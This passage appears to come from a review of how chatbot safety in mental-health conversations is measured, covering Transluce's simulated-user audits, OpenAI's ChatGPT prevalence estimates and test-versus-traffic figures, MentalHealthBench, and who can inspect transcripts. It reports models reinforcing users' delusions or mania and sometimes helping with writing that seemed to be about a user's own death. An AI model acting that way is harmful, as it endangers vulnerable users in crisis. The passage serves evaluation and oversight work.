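The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Transluce found almost no cases of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. The remaining problems often arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own death.

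These percentages can't serve as estimates for ordinary use, because Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult edge cases. The number of conversations is also less informative than it looks, because they involve only 157 simulated users. If Transluce divided the conversations evenly, each user talked to each model variant about four times, which makes the test very thorough for those users.

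OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their developer APIs with their consumer apps. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. This is reassuring for evaluators who have only the API, but a banner can change whether a session counts as a success. In the Ash audit, 456 sessions counted as successes because of the banner. Transluce could test older models such as GPT-4o only through the API, because the companies had withdrawn them from the apps. It therefore measured improvement over time in the models rather than in the apps, and users of the older apps may have had a different experience.

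Transluce defends simulation on the usual grounds that it is safe and repeatable, since the same 157 simulated users can talk to a model from 2024 and one from 2026. We can't learn from an audit of Ash how GPT-5 would have answered the person with the private code. But measuring how often a failure happens still requires real conversations.

### What OpenAI has measured in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than one billion. If the share of users hasn't changed, at least 1.5 million people a week have such conversations.

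OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially. When the messages being counted are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can distort the estimate. If 500 messages in a million contain signs of suicidal thinking, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Counting flags would put the share at about 0.145%, nearly three times the true figure of 0.05%. People can correct for false alarms by reading a sample of flagged messages, but finding the missed ones means searching through an enormous number of unflagged messages.

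In October 2025, OpenAI published the estimates along with figures on how much an update to GPT-5 reduced unwanted replies in real traffic, and how the old and new versions scored on deliberately difficult test conversations. Comparing the two sets of figures provides a rare check of whether tests predict how a model's behavior will change in real use.

| Subject | Weekly users | Fall in unwanted replies in real traffic | Failures on hard tests, old and new | Fall on hard tests |
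|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.07% | 65% | 73%, 8% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 23%, 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | about 80% | 50%, 3% | 94% |

The tests correctly indicated improvement on all three subjects. They came close to the size of the improvement on suicide and self-harm but overstated it on the other two. OpenAI says the failure rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, because it chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. Other safeguards came into use along with the new model, so the comparison on suicide doesn't isolate the model's effect.

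OpenAI reports only the relative improvement in real traffic. A 65% fall could mean that unwanted replies went from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, which is a large difference for a user in danger. OpenAI also counts a reply as "unwanted" if it doesn't fully comply with the company's own guidelines, whether or not it harms anyone.

Clinicians reviewed about 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so a score such as 91% compliance partly reflects whose judgment the automated grader was trained to match. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents baseline safety evaluations alongside these results, and OpenAI said it would extend those evaluations to emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies for future models.

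### Turning real traffic into tests

An audit can only find failures that have already reached users. Production-based evaluations, like those of Williams and colleagues, can find failures earlier by testing an unreleased model on real conversations. OpenAI described this kind of evaluation in December 2025.

For crises, the main obstacle is rarity. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a random sample of 100,000 messages would include only about 50 with signs of suicidal thinking. To collect more, a developer has to search for them with a detector. The finished test will then underrepresent whatever the detector tends to miss, which could include messages like those in the private code that the Ash classifier failed to recognise. A test of suicide risk built from real production messages can therefore still have poor coverage.

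Such a test also has to stay inside the company, because users didn't write their messages for publication. OpenAI instead used synthetic conversations for MentalHealthBench, the benchmark it released publicly in September 2026. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news item and so a weak source, reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 of these conversations in 19 languages, produced with privacy-protecting technology. It also lists 5,262 weighted scoring criteria and four types of user, including teenagers, adults and carers.

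OpenAI says that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop the benchmark, and that it goes beyond the emergencies most earlier tests focused on. Including everyday stress and difficult relationships should bring its subjects closer to ordinary use. OpenAI describes the conversations as realistic, and it has the data to check this directly by comparing the synthetic users with real ChatGPT users on the behaviours that Mehri and colleagues measured. The languages also need separate checks, because 1,215 conversations in 19 languages is an average of only 64 each.

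### Who can see the conversations

The strongest evidence about real use comes from companies reporting on their own products. Outsiders can verify much more of some reports than of others.

| Work | Who had access to real use | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Ash audit | Slingshot AI's researchers and the reviewing psychologists | Counts, test prompts and judge instructions |
| Slingshot AI's simulator | The company's research team | Training method and summary results |
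| Transluce's evaluation | OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave Transluce anonymised information | MHUsage, simulated transcripts, user profiles, scoring rules and judgments |
| OpenAI's prevalence estimates | OpenAI | Percentages and a general description of the method |

Another laboratory can rerun Transluce's judges on the released transcripts and dispute any individual verdict. Nobody outside Slingshot AI can do the same for the sessions in the Ash audit, and Zhu and colleagues say their transcripts are unavailable because mental health data are sensitive. Publishing the transcripts would be worse than leaving the results unverified, because people who know the speaker could recognize an account of a divorce or an assault even with the names removed.

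University involvement only partly helps. A New York University ethics board approved both Slingshot AI studies, and Matteo Malgaroli, a researcher at the university, worked on both. But ethics approval concerns the treatment of participants, not the accuracy of the results, and Malgaroli's research received funding from Slingshot AI as well as the US National Institute of Mental Health.

Agreements like Transluce's are a partial answer. Transluce published a template of its contracts with the three companies and disclosed the conditions under which it worked, so readers can judge how independent it was. They still have to trust that OpenAI and Anthropic selected and summarised the usage data fairly. An outside auditor could reduce the need for that trust by choosing the sampling dates and defining failure in advance, then having the company run the analysis on its own machines. The auditor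 would also need to read some of the conversations under supervision, including ones the company's detectors had not flagged, because the counts would leave out any failures the detectors missed.

A crisis charity that runs its own text line has an easier task because the conversations it needs are much more common there. If one texter in twenty is at risk of suicide, a random sample of 2,000 transcripts will contain about 100 such conversations, and counsellors already bound by confidentiality can read the whole sample without relying on a detector. If the chatbot handled all 100 safely, its failure rate with texters at risk could still be as high as 3%.
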